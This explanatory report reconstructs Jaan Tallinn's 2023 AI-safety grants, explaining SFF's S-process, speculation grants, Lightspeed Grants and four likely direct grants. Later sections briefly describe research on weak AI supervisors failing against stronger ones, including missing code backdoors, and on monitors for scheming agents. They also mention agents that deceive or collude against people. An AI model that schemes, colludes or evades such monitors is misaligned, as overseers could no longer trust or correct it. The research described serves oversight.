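# Jaan Tallinn's Direct Grants in 2023, Outside the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants

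## How did Jaan Tallinn give away money in 2023?

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian technology entrepreneur, a founding engineer of Skype, and a leading private donor to AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. He helped found two institutions that study such dangers, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. TIME cited both when it put him on its 2026 philanthropy list (Estonian World, *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*, 2026). Kahn (2020) wrote in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn had arguably done more about that threat than any other technology investor.

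Tallinn explained his aim in a reply to a reader of his 2023 results. He wrote that the top priority should be to slow down "the extinction race", and quickly, because success would leave time for more deliberate interventions. Where people lived and whom he knew also shaped his giving. When he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford, and he recalled in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he found his collaborators there.

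### The pledge and the 2023 sum

In 2020 Tallinn tied his giving to a formula. Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, announced a page setting out his philanthropic policies and a concrete commitment for the years 2020 to 2024. The yearly minimum was 20,000 times the lowest price that ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, reached in that year. In 2023 the low was $1,190.03, so the sum is:

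20,000 × $1,190.03 = $23,800,600, or about $23.8 million.

The formula suits a donor who holds ether, because selling 20,000 coins on any day of the year would bring in at least the committed amount, which is based on the year's lowest price. The dollar amount therefore isn't certain until the year ends.

In *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn, posting under his first name, reported that his donations had funded $44 million of "endpoint grants" in 2023, or $43.2 million without software development and administration (jaan, 2024). Even the smaller figure is more than 80 percent above his minimum commitment for the year. It is also the better figure to compare with 2024, when he reported $51 million of endpoint grants and counted $2.0 million of overhead and software separately. His 2024 commitment was $42 million, so he exceeded it by a much smaller margin.

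An endpoint grant is money that reaches the organisation or person doing the work, rather than an intermediary. The distinction matters because several of the organisations Tallinn supports make grants themselves. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, he reported $22 million in endpoint grants for that year, but warned that $1.9 million of it had gone to organisations that re-grant, including the Long-Term Future Fund, and that some of this probably did not belong in the total. He left it in because he was comfortably above his commitment either way.

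Fiscal sponsorship, which appears throughout the 2023 lists, is different from re-granting. It allows a project without its own charitable status to receive money through a charity that has it. For example, Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, received its 2023 money through the Center for Applied Rationality, which is the name on the payment.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the S-process

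Much of the money Tallinn gave away in 2023 went to grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, organises their evaluation and recommends grants, and the donors then decide what to pay. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. SFF has always had close ties to him, but the assessors are independent, their membership changes, and they may back applications outside his stated priorities.

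SFF ran two rounds in 2023, each with six assessors, whom it calls recommenders. Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute funded both. SFF uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", which centers on a curve called a marginal value function. Each recommender uses this curve to show how much good they estimate each further dollar to an applicant would do. The first dollars to a promising group may do far more good than the millionth.

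An invented example shows how the curves determine grants. A laboratory and a newsletter have applied, and Ann and Ben are the recommenders. The funder has $60,000 and allocates half of it according to each recommender's judgments. Ann and Ben each score successive blocks of $10,000.

| | 1st block | 2nd block | 3rd block | 4th block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, laboratory | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ann, newsletter | 9 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
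| Ben, laboratory | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Ben, newsletter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The software lets them take turns. On each turn, a recommender's next $10,000 block goes wherever that person sees the most value, given what the applicants already have. Ann starts with the newsletter (9) and Ben with the laboratory (10). Ann's second block also goes to the newsletter, because she values its second block at 7 and the laboratory's at only 4. Ben stays with the laboratory. After each recommender has taken three turns, each applicant has $30,000.

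If the scores had been averaged, the laboratory's blocks would have scored 8, 6.5, 5 and 3, and the newsletter's 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 0. Funding the six highest-scoring blocks would then have given the laboratory $40,000 and the newsletter $20,000, so Ben's indifference would have reduced the newsletter's grant by a third. SFF intends the turn-taking to counter this effect. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) explains that the system generally favours applicants with at least one enthusiastic recommender and does not require all of them to be enthusiastic.

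The first table of grants is a draft. The recommenders then meet, vote on which applications most need discussion, debate them, and change their curves. If Ben persuaded Ann that the newsletter's third block was worth 1 instead of 5, her last turn would go to the laboratory (2), and the split would become $40,000 to $20,000. The funders also have curves, which show how much they want to defer to each recommender. A funder who trusted Ben twice as much as Ann could give him $40,000 to direct and her $20,000, with the same effect on the outcome. Inputs become final at the end of the last meeting, and in 2023 the funders could then adjust the amounts once more.

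The first 2023 round produced 30 recommendations totaling about $20.5 million. For the second, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) estimated $9 million to $21 million and opened the process to for-profit companies for the first time, provided they wanted the money for philanthropic purposes. Tallinn was to pay most or all of those grants through a sister company, Survival and Flourishing .Com.

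SFF's recommendations are advisory, so the amounts it lists may not match what a donor paid in a given calendar year. When SFF announced the first round, it warned that some grants might fall through for logistical reasons and that others might appear later.

### Speculation grants

An S-process round takes months, and some applicants cannot wait. SFF offers them speculation grants, which individuals with their own budgets approve ahead of the round. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, an early member of the scheme, wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn was in effect giving him $200,000 to distribute as he saw fit. The programme later grew to about 20 grantors with $10 million between them (*SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*). By February 2025 it had about 40 grantors with roughly $20 million, all of it from Tallinn (Survival and Flourishing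 Fund, *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*).

Speculation grants are advances on the main round. If an applicant has already received Y dollars and the S-process then recommends Z in total, SFF recommends a further payment of max(0, Z − Y). The AI Objectives Institute had already received $140,000 when the first 2023 round recommended $492,000, so $352,000 was still to come. The Centre for the Governance of AI had received $315,000 and the round recommended only $116,000, so it kept the $315,000 and got nothing more. An advance can therefore determine the size of a grant even if later assessors recommend less. In the second round, the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, which trains new researchers, had a speculation grant of $885,000, while later recommendations came to about $346,000.

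The next round's assessment of grantors' past grants restrains them because it affects their future budgets. SFF records an "impact future" for each grant, a non-binding entry that later raises the grantor's budget by an amount that depends on how the S-process values the grant. In SFF's example, a grantor called Alice has $200,000 and grants $50,000 to one organisation, leaving $150,000. The recommenders' curves then value that grant at $33,000, measured against the most valuable dollar in the whole round. (If Alice is also a recommender, the software first removes her own scores.) Tallinn separately chooses how much to put into replenishing budgets, depending on how large he wants the programme to be. If he chooses three times the total assessed value, Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 back and ends with $249,000. If he chooses only the assessed value, she ends with $183,000.

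### Lightspeed Grants

In 2023 Tallinn also became the main funder of a second programme, Lightspeed Grants, run by Lightcone Infrastructure. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (Habryka, 2023) announced a budget of $5 million and said applicants could request between $5,000 and $5 million through an application that should take an hour or two. Applications closed on 6 July. Most applicants were to hear back within 60 days, and those who asked for a faster "venture grant" within 14.

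Oliver Habryka, who led the programme, had spent more than five years in grantmaking, including at SFF, and thought the existing funds were slow and made applicants do unnecessary work. He also wanted to end what he called "donor-chicken", in which each donor holds back to see whether another will pay first. He described Lightspeed as a kind of spinoff from SFF and a way to create competition between mechanisms for distributing money from Tallinn and other funders. The two did compete in one respect, since none of Lightspeed's evaluators took part in the neighbouring SFF rounds. But they were closely related technically, and the venture grants even came out of the budgets of SFF's speculation grantors.

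Habryka described the allocation rule more precisely than SFF's announcements do. The software first calculates what each evaluator would fund alone. If several evaluators have funded the same dollar of an applicant's budget, they split the cost and each gets the rest back. They spend the refunds on whatever they would fund next, and the process repeats until the refunds are close to zero.

Under this rule, Ann and Ben each start by allocating $30,000 as if they were the only donor. Ann gives the newsletter $20,000 and the laboratory $10,000, while Ben gives the laboratory everything. Both have paid for the laboratory's first $10,000, so each gets $5,000 back. Ann gives hers to the newsletter and Ben gives his to the laboratory, so the newsletter ends up with $25,000 and the laboratory with $35,000. The newsletter gets slightly less than under simple turn-taking because Ann pays half of the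 $10,000 that Ben would have given the laboratory anyway.

The round exceeded its budget when more money arrived after the first decisions, and Lightspeed reversed some of its rejections. Its organiser later put the total at around $10 million in the forum thread *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?* The list in Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which covers SFF's second round and includes Lightspeed's grants at Tallinn's request, gives $9.62 million. Many of the grants were small, and some were only a few thousand dollars to one person.

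Running the programme was expensive for Lightcone. Five evaluators received $20,000 each, and the round took about eight months of staff time. The organiser thought further rounds would need about $500,000 a year for operations, and named funding as one of the main obstacles to a second round.

Lightspeed decided its grants first, and SFF took them into account in its own second round to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both. An organisation could still receive money through several of Tallinn's channels. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, appears in the joint list with $277,169 through Lightspeed, $490,000 through SFF and $115,331 through Survival and Flourishing .Com.

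### Direct giving and the 2023 overview

Tallinn could also give directly. SFF's rules let funders make grants that the S-process did not endorse, and use what they learn from the process to do so. Direct giving needs no application round or agreement among assessors, but the donor has to find the opportunity, and Habryka complained that donors acting alone mostly find opportunities among friends and acquaintances. Tallinn made at least one large direct grant in 2023, when he gave $1 million to a research group at MIT. SFF called this grant "unilateral". SFF's cumulative list has a heading for grants that its Initiative Committee made outside the S-process, but only from 2024.

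The main source on Tallinn's 2023 giving is an overview he posted on LessWrong on 20 May 2024, which contains little more than the $44 million total and the comparison with the pledge. It links to a list of individual donations on his site, jaan.info, but the site could not be opened, and several searches failed to find its text. A reader called Diziet, who found the list in date order with no way to sort it, copied the ten largest entries into a comment under the post. They range from $2.8 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation to $909,000 for the Center for AI Safety and total $14.0 million, a little under a third of the year's giving. Each entry gives the amount, recipient and purpose, but not the channel through which the grant was made.

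## Which of the 2023 grants were direct?

Four of Tallinn's ten largest grants in 2023, totaling $5.8 million, were almost certainly direct. The test is whether a grant also appears in the lists that SFF and Lightspeed published. The table below compares the ten entries in Diziet's comment on jaan's overview with the two 2023 rounds in SFF's cumulative list.

| Recipient | Tallinn's list | SFF's list | Likely channel |
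|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $2,800,000 | none | Direct |
| Alignment Research Center, for its Evals Team | $1,846,000 | $3,247,000 | SFF |
| Center for Applied Rationality, for Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,733,000 | $1,733,000 | SFF |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,327,000 | $1,327,000 | SFF |
| Manifold for Charity, for Manifold Markets | $1,241,000 | $1,241,000 | SFF |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | $1,159,000 | $1,159,000 | SFF |
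| Carnegie Mellon University, for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab | $1,000,000 | none | Direct |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for the Tegmark group | $1,000,000 | $223,000 | Direct |
| Meridian Prime | $1,000,000 | none | Direct |
| Center for AI Safety | $909,000 | $909,000 | SFF and Lightspeed |

### The grants that came through SFF

Five entries match SFF's list to the dollar. Four are from the first round: Lightcone; the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing the worst outcomes of advanced AI; the prediction-market site Manifold; and ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Amounts as specific as $1,733,000 and $1,327,000 would not realistically match by coincidence.

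In its second-round announcement, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) listed $893,000 for the Center for AI Safety through SFF and $16,154 through Lightspeed. The total of $909,154 matches Tallinn's figure of $909,000 to the nearest thousand, so he seems to have recorded both sums as one grant.

The Evals Team at the Alignment Research Center, which tested advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, matches by recipient only. SFF recommended $3,247,000 and Tallinn listed $1,846,000. The difference is the share of the round's other funder, the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) includes $1,401,000 for the same team, and the two amounts add up exactly:

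$1,846,000 + $1,401,000 = $3,247,000

SFF's cumulative list nevertheless puts the whole $3,247,000 under Tallinn's name. It does the same with every other grant in the first round, although SFF named both funders when it announced the results. Anyone who adds up the entries labelled "Jaan Tallinn" will therefore credit him with some of FLI's money.

FLI's share also helps with an awkward gap in the matching. If Tallinn had paid every SFF recommendation in full and in one piece, all those above $909,000 would be among his ten largest grants. Three are missing. Two were for FAR AI, a nonprofit that runs AI safety research ($2,028,000 and $1,063,000), and one was for Redwood Research, which works on AI alignment ($1,098,000). Seven of the grants in FLI's report fit first-round recommendations:

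| Recipient | SFF recommended | Already advanced | FLI's grant | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center, Evals Team | $3,247,000 | – | $1,401,000 | $1,846,000 |
| FAR AI, general support | $2,028,000 | $170,000 | $1,858,000 | $0 |
| Redwood Research | $1,098,000 | – | $500,000 | $598,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, work with a Berkeley AI center | $631,000 | $150,000 | $481,000 | $0 |
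| University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory | $380,000 | – | $380,000 | $0 |
| Ought | $358,000 | – | $358,000 | $0 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | – | $22,000 | $0 |

The advances are speculation grants. FLI's seven grants total exactly $5,000,000, which looks like a fixed budget for the round and makes the matches less likely to be accidental.

On these figures, FLI covered all that remained of FAR AI's larger recommendation. The smaller one, for FAR AI's laboratories, had $683,000 left after a $380,000 advance. That was too little for the top ten, as was Redwood's remaining $598,000. The evidence is weakest for Redwood, because none of Tallinn's published entries confirms the $598,000, whereas his own list includes the Evals Team's remainder.

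FLI's contribution and the advances are enough to explain all three absences if Tallinn entered advances and later payments separately. It is also possible that he paid in instalments, that some of the money went out in another year, or that a grant fell through.

The ranking is by entry, so it can omit an organisation that received several medium-sized grants. FAR AI's two advances and the $683,000 balance total $1,233,000, enough to put it in a ranking by recipient. An organisation that received several direct grants could be missing for the same reason.

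### The four direct grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation, Carnegie Mellon's lab and Meridian Prime appear in neither of the 2023 rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), nor among the Lightspeed grants in SFF's joint list. The listed Lightspeed grants add up to the stated total of $9.62 million, so the list can't be missing a grant of $1 million. The largest was $493,000, for the AI alignment group Orthogonal.

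SFF's 2021 and 2022 rounds include nothing for the Cooperative AI Foundation or Meridian Prime, so their 2023 grants are probably not older SFF recommendations that Tallinn paid late. Those rounds do include Carnegie Mellon, with $11,000 in 2021 and $244,000 in 2022, but that money was for its Laboratory for Social Minds. Speculation grants are also an unlikely source, since the largest in either 2023 round was $885,000.

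The amounts are also evidence that these grants were direct. All four grants marked as direct are multiples of $100,000, as one would expect if a person chose the figures. Only two of the 30 S-process recommendations in the first 2023 round were multiples of $100,000, compared with 25 of the 28 grants that SFF's Initiative Committee made outside the S-process in 2024. Round amounts aren't conclusive, because the S-process recommended exactly $1,000,000 for Lightcone in 2022, but four out of four would be unusual for it.

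The Survival and Flourishing Fund itself called the MIT grant unilateral, so we don't have to infer that it was direct. It went to the research group of Max Tegmark, a physicist and FLI's president. Tallinn made the grant before the second round was over. The S-process then recommended $223,000, less than a quarter of what he had already given, and FLI contributed nothing.

The larger of the two MIT amounts replaced the smaller, as with an oversized speculation grant, so the Tegmark group was to receive $1,000,000 in all. SFF's cumulative list is misleading here because it gives only the $223,000. A reader of that list alone would think the group received a modest grant through the S-process, when Tallinn decided on the whole payment himself.

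SFF documents one of the four grants as direct. The main evidence that the other three were direct is that they don't appear in the published lists, and to a lesser degree that their amounts are round. This evidence is good, but it doesn't rule out an adviser or intermediary that published nothing.

### How much did Tallinn give directly?

One way to estimate Tallinn's direct grants is to subtract the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations from his total. In the fund's cumulative list, the amounts under his name are $20.08 million for the first round and $9.61 million for the second, or $29.69 million together. He reported $43.2 million in endpoint grants, which leaves $13.5 million for Lightspeed, direct grants and differences in timing.

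Subtracting Lightspeed's $9.62 million would leave $3.9 million, which can't be right because the four direct grants alone were $5.8 million. The subtraction removes too much because the first-round figure contains FLI's $5.0 million and the second-round figure already includes about $2.0 million of Lightspeed money. The Center for AI Safety's $909,000 is an example of this overlap.

A better estimate starts from SFF's combined total for the second round, $21.29 million, which counts each Lightspeed grant and each advance only once. That total also includes FLI's contribution and the MIT grant, so both must be subtracted.

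| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| First-round recommendations | 20.08 |
| Less FLI's seven grants | −5.00 |
| Second round, with Lightspeed and advances | 21.29 |
| Less FLI's share of the second round | −1.55 |
| Less Tallinn's grant to the Tegmark group | −1.00 |
| **Tallinn's money through the two funds** | **33.82** |

Subtracting $33.8 million from $43.2 million leaves $9.4 million. The four known direct grants account for $5.8 million of this, and the remaining $3.6 million is unexplained.

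Two small corrections would lower the remainder. The Centre for the Governance of AI kept an advance that was $199,000 larger than its first-round recommendation. SFF announced $460,000 for PIBBSS, a program that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, but later left that amount out of the first round in its cumulative list. If Tallinn paid both amounts in 2023, the remainder falls to $8.7 million, of which $2.9 million is unexplained.

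The Long-Term Future Fund re-grants its money, and the second-round table lists $762,000 to it from Tallinn through SFF and Lightspeed combined. Tallinn's 2021 total included re-granted money. If his 2023 total left it out, the remainder would be $762,000 higher.

Timing matters more than any of these. Tallinn's total is for a calendar year, while SFF's lists are organised by round. The first round probably causes little trouble, since Austin's *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (2023) reposted its results on 30 April, eight months before the year ended. The Future of Life Institute had published its part by 6 July, the date on *Alignment Research Center* (2023), its page for the Evals Team grant.

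The timing of the second round is less certain. The Center for AI Safety's grant is in Tallinn's 2023 list, so at least some of the money counted toward that year. If he paid any of it in 2024, the remainder calculated above is too low. For example, if he paid $2 million of it in 2024, the remainder would be $11.4 million instead of $9.4 million.

Late payments from 2022 would have the opposite effect. SFF made 28 recommendations in the second half of that year, worth about $9.5 million. Only two were larger than $909,000, and they went to the Alignment Research Center ($2,179,000) and Lightcone ($1,000,000). Neither is in the 2023 top ten, so Tallinn probably didn't pay them that year, at least not in a single payment. The other 26 came to about $6.3 million. If he paid a little over half of that in 2023, it would account for the entire $3.6 million, and there may have been no smaller direct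 grants.

The four identified grants are therefore the firmest figure, at about 13 percent of the $43.2 million. The full remainder of $9.4 million, about 22 percent, is a reasonable estimate of how large the direct channel could have been, though the amount could have been higher because second-round money may have gone out in 2024.

Tallinn later told a reader who asked about the yearly totals on SFF's page that about half of his philanthropy was not listed there. This fits 2023 fairly well. Without FLI's $5.0 million, his part of SFF's cumulative list is $24.7 million, which leaves $18.5 million, or 43 percent of the year's total, off the page. But around $9.1 million of that was money from Lightspeed and speculation grants that the cumulative list omits. The unlisted grants were therefore not all direct, and his remark doesn't mean that he chose half of his grants himself.

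If the unexplained $3.6 million consisted of direct grants, there must have been at least four of them, because none could exceed $909,000, the smallest of the top ten. Identifying their recipients would take the complete list, and Diziet copied only ten entries. Even with the complete list, a small entry missing from SFF's and Lightspeed's lists could be an instalment or an advance.

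## Who received the direct grants, and what reasons did Tallinn give?

Almost two thirds of the $5.8 million in identified direct grants went to cooperative AI, a young research field, through the Cooperative AI Foundation and a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Meridian Prime, a little-known Colorado nonprofit, and Max Tegmark's research group at MIT shared the rest equally. Tallinn gave no reason for funding any of the four recipients beyond a few words about what the money was for.

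### The Cooperative AI Foundation

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems with different goals can avoid destructive conflict and find outcomes that suit all of them. If two companies each have an AI agent negotiate a contract, both agents may do exactly what their owners want and still fail to reach a deal, because one bluffs about its limits and the other carries out a threat. Much AI safety research tries to make a single system do what people intend, which wouldn't prevent this failure because it arises between the systems.

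The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, and it acknowledges that cooperative skills can also be used to do harm. An agent that understands what others want can propose a better deal, but it can also deceive them more effectively. Similarly, an agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. The foundation therefore aims for "differential progress", which means supporting work that advances the beneficial skills more than the ones that also help an agent manipulate or coerce. That is hard to do because a funder has to guess how people will use a result before anyone has produced it.

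The foundation began with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. Tallinn's $2.8 million equals about 19 percent of that commitment. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) puts the foundation's new grants in 2024 at £657,000, or roughly $840,000, so $2.8 million would pay for more than three years of grants at that rate.

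Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, chairs the board, whose other members include Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind. Lewis Hammond directs the research. The foundation appointed its first chief executive only in 2026, when Fernández Ashman announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker would join in October from the UK's AI Security Institute.

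Much of the foundation's work since the grant has gone into building up the field. In 2024 it ran its second summer school and chose 16 doctoral fellows from 150 applicants. In February 2025 it published a long report on the risks of many AI agents interacting, which covers agents that fail to coordinate, fight, or collude against people's interests. Tilli cautioned that many of the research grants were for unfinished projects and that it was too early to judge their long-term effect.

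The foundation's Concordia Contest, which attracted 197 participants and 878 submissions in 2024, produced a more concrete result. Entrants built agents from language models, and the organisers placed them in written scenarios, such as negotiations and collective projects, where the characters' interests partly conflicted. The agents had to find opportunities for mutual gain with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith et al., 2025) found that the agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially when they needed to persuade others or enforce a norm. The agents ran on models that are now old, so the method will probably remain useful for longer than the scores.

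### The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab

The Carnegie Mellon laboratory, FOCAL, works on the theory behind the same problem. Its head, Vincent Conitzer, is a computer scientist who also advises the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation gave $500,000 for 2021 to 2025 to help establish the lab, and Tallinn's single grant was twice that amount.

FOCAL's starting point is that AI agents differ from the human players game theorists usually have in mind. Anyone with an agent's code can copy it, inspect it, or run it in advance to see what the agent will do. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, showed how this could make cooperation rational even in a game the agents play only once.

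Suppose two programs must each decide whether to give up $1 so that the other gains $3. If both give it up, each ends up $2 ahead. But each program does better by keeping its dollar whatever the other does, so ordinary theory predicts that both will keep it and neither will gain anything.

Both programs now watch a simulation of their own encounter before they choose. The simulated programs do the same, and so on. Each simulation has some chance of failing to start, so the chain eventually ends. The innermost pair chooses first, and every pair further out sees all the earlier choices. No program can determine whether it is in the real encounter or in a simulation.

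Suppose each simulation starts with probability 0.9, and the programs cooperate until they see someone defect, after which they always defect. The first program to choose has a 10 percent chance of being in the real encounter. If it defects, its expected gain is:

0.1 × $3 + 0.9 × $0 = $0.30

If it cooperates, it can expect $2. If the probability is p, it does at least as well by cooperating when 3(1 − p) ≤ 2, or p ≥ 1/3. The paper's general result is that such an encounter is equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, so known results about cooperation in repeated games also apply here.

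However, the simulations must be accurate, and both sides must trust them. A company that let a rival run its negotiating agent in advance would also reveal its bargaining position. The theorem therefore gives a condition under which cooperation is possible, but doesn't show how real developers would meet it. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as in ordinary repeated games.

### The Tegmark group at MIT

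Around 2023 Tegmark's group concentrated on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained neural network computes internally. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of places, historical figures, artworks and other items. They then trained linear probes, simple formulas for reading a quantity off a network's internal activity. The probes could estimate where a place was or when a person had lived. A successful probe shows that the network holds the information in an easily readable form, but doesn't by itself show that the model uses it to answer questions.

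Tegmark had a more ambitious use in mind for such work. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), he and Steve Omohundro proposed that people should rely on powerful AI only where a computer-checked proof guarantees that it meets stated requirements. Researchers would use interpretability to extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code that a proof can cover. Many people see a difficulty in specifying the requirements. It is feasible to prove that a program never sends data to an unapproved address, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "does no harm to people", and a proof covers only the requirements that have been stated.

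A later paper from the group deals with supervision without such proofs. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They treated supervision as a contest and rated both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a 400-point advantage means winning about ten games in eleven. They also allowed chains of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one that then checks the next. At a 400-point gap, the estimated success rates were:

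| Task | Supervision succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These games are simplified, so their exact percentages shouldn't be applied to real laboratories. The differences in results between tasks are more informative, because they suggest a method that works fairly well for debate may be nearly useless for finding sabotaged code.

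Tallinn listed the MIT money as a gift to the group "for General Support", so Tegmark could spend it on any of this research. The gift was not to Tegmark's other organisation, the Future of Life Institute, which was deeply involved in advocacy over the EU's AI Act in 2023. SFF's much smaller recommendation for the group is the best available guide to the grant's relative size.

### Meridian Prime and the AI Safety Fund

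The $1 million to Meridian Prime was almost certainly Tallinn's contribution to the AI Safety Fund, which makes research grants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists Tallinn among the philanthropic backers, along with Eric Schmidt and two foundations. It says the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, would administer the money.

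Meridian Prime was the legal entity that did so. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* calls it the fund's "independent administrator" but uses the Institute's name elsewhere on the page. The fund's December 2024 call for proposals also went out under Meridian Prime's name.

Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime* lists two $1 million grants to the organisation. One came from a Schmidt fund and was marked for the AI Safety Fund. The other came from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, and was for general support. The amount and purpose of this second grant also match those in Tallinn's list.

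Founders Pledge's American arm appears to have paid many of Tallinn's grants that year. Grantexec's *Founders Pledge Inc* lists its 2023 payments, which include $1 million for the Carnegie Mellon lab, $909,000 for the Center for AI Safety and about $1.1 million for MIT, partly for the "Tegmark Lab Fund". They also include $598,000 for Redwood Research, exactly what remained of SFF's recommendation after the Future of Life Institute's share. This supplies evidence that was missing from the weakest part of the earlier matching of grants. The list does not name the donors, and some payments, such as one for a climate project at Tsinghua University, have no visible connection with Tallinn.

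The list includes both SFF grants and direct ones, so payment through Founders Pledge doesn't show who chose the recipient. The largest payment on the list was $2.54 million, so the Cooperative AI Foundation's $2.8 million must have come through another channel or in several payments.

The timing also supports this. For the financial year that ended in September 2023, Meridian Prime filed only a postcard return, a form for organisations that normally take in $50,000 or less, so a $1 million grant in Tallinn's 2023 list would have arrived between October and December, just as the fund was starting. According to Impala, Meridian Prime's revenue in the 2024 filing year was $13.1 million, about what one would expect if most of it was the fund's money. Tallinn's grant is roughly 8 percent of that revenue.

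No available document gives the size of Tallinn's contribution to the fund or marks this particular grant for it. The grant was for "general support", so Meridian Prime could have spent the money on something else. But the money was very probably meant for the fund, because Meridian Prime had hardly any earlier income and received the $1 million from a named backer of the fund in the quarter of its launch.

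The fund's main purpose was to pay for evaluations and red teaming, in which researchers test a model for dangerous abilities or deliberately try to make it misbehave. Its first grants, in April 2024, went to researchers the fund had approached. An open competition followed, and in December 2025 the fund announced grants totaling more than $5 million to 11 more recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. Another grant went to a University of Toronto project on how language-model agents sanction one another, which is similar to the Cooperative AI Foundation's work.

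By then the fund had lost its outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, which announced in May that a financial crisis was forcing it to wind down (Meridian Institute, 2025). The Forum then took over the fund. This matters because the Forum's founding members make the models that grantees may be testing. The fund had also supported only research on deployed models from the beginning, so it would not cover a dangerous ability that a company found and studied before release.

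### Tallinn's stated reasons

Tallinn's list gives the purpose of three of the four grants as general support, and for the fourth it only names the Carnegie Mellon lab. Recipients of general support can choose which projects to fund, so these entries indicate that Tallinn trusted the three organisations with the money, but not which part of their work he valued.

Two of the recipients also fund others' work. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes research grants, and Meridian Prime made them for the AI Safety Fund. Tallinn seems to have counted the $3.8 million they received together as endpoint grants, even though some of it would reach researchers only after another round of selection. He had warned about such a case in his 2021 results.

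Tallinn came closest to giving a general reason in a comment under his overview, where he called slowing "the extinction race" the top priority. He wrote it in May 2024, after making the grants, in reply to a reader who had asked about rationality and policy work, not about these grants. In the same reply he said that interventions one can confidently call net positive are "surprisingly rare", because it is often unclear whether an action helps or harms. He later described this uncertainty as a recurring subject in SFF's debates.

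The four grants are a poor fit for slowing the race quickly. None of them paid for a campaign to restrict AI development. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer, and FOCAL's theorems are at least as far from practical use. Interpretability and model evaluations could give governments evidence for restrictions, but that would slow the race only if someone acted on the evidence. Most of this work looks more like the "more deliberate interventions" that Tallinn hoped a slower race would leave time for. His comment doesn't rule out funding such work while also trying to slow the race. He also gave money through SFF and Lightspeed, so these four grants are not enough to tell how he weighted his whole budget.

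Tallinn has also published a list of funding priorities, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends to its assessors as a guide. By 2025 it included:

- liability laws and labelling requirements for AI
- certification of data centres
- speed limits on AI development
- committees with the power to veto it
- a global off-switch

Tallinn agreed at that point that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update. He would therefore have written it in 2024 or earlier, possibly after he made the 2023 grants. If the grants are compared with the list anyway, the one to the AI Safety Fund comes closest to matching it, since a regulator who wanted to veto a model or hold its developer liable would need tests of what the model can do. The two cooperative AI grants, the largest part of the money, don't match anything on the list.

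## How did direct giving compare with the two funds?

Tallinn's largest direct grants were no bigger, on average, than the largest ones he made on SFF's recommendation. The channels differed more in who chose the recipients and how much outsiders could learn about those choices than in grant size.

### Grant size

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) cumulative list, the median grant under Tallinn's name was $380,000 in the first 2023 round and $97,000 in the second. Both median grants happened to come from outside his giving through SFF. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to have paid the whole $380,000 grant, for a University of Chicago laboratory. The $97,000 grant, for the training programme MATS London, was a Lightspeed payment that SFF had merged into its list.

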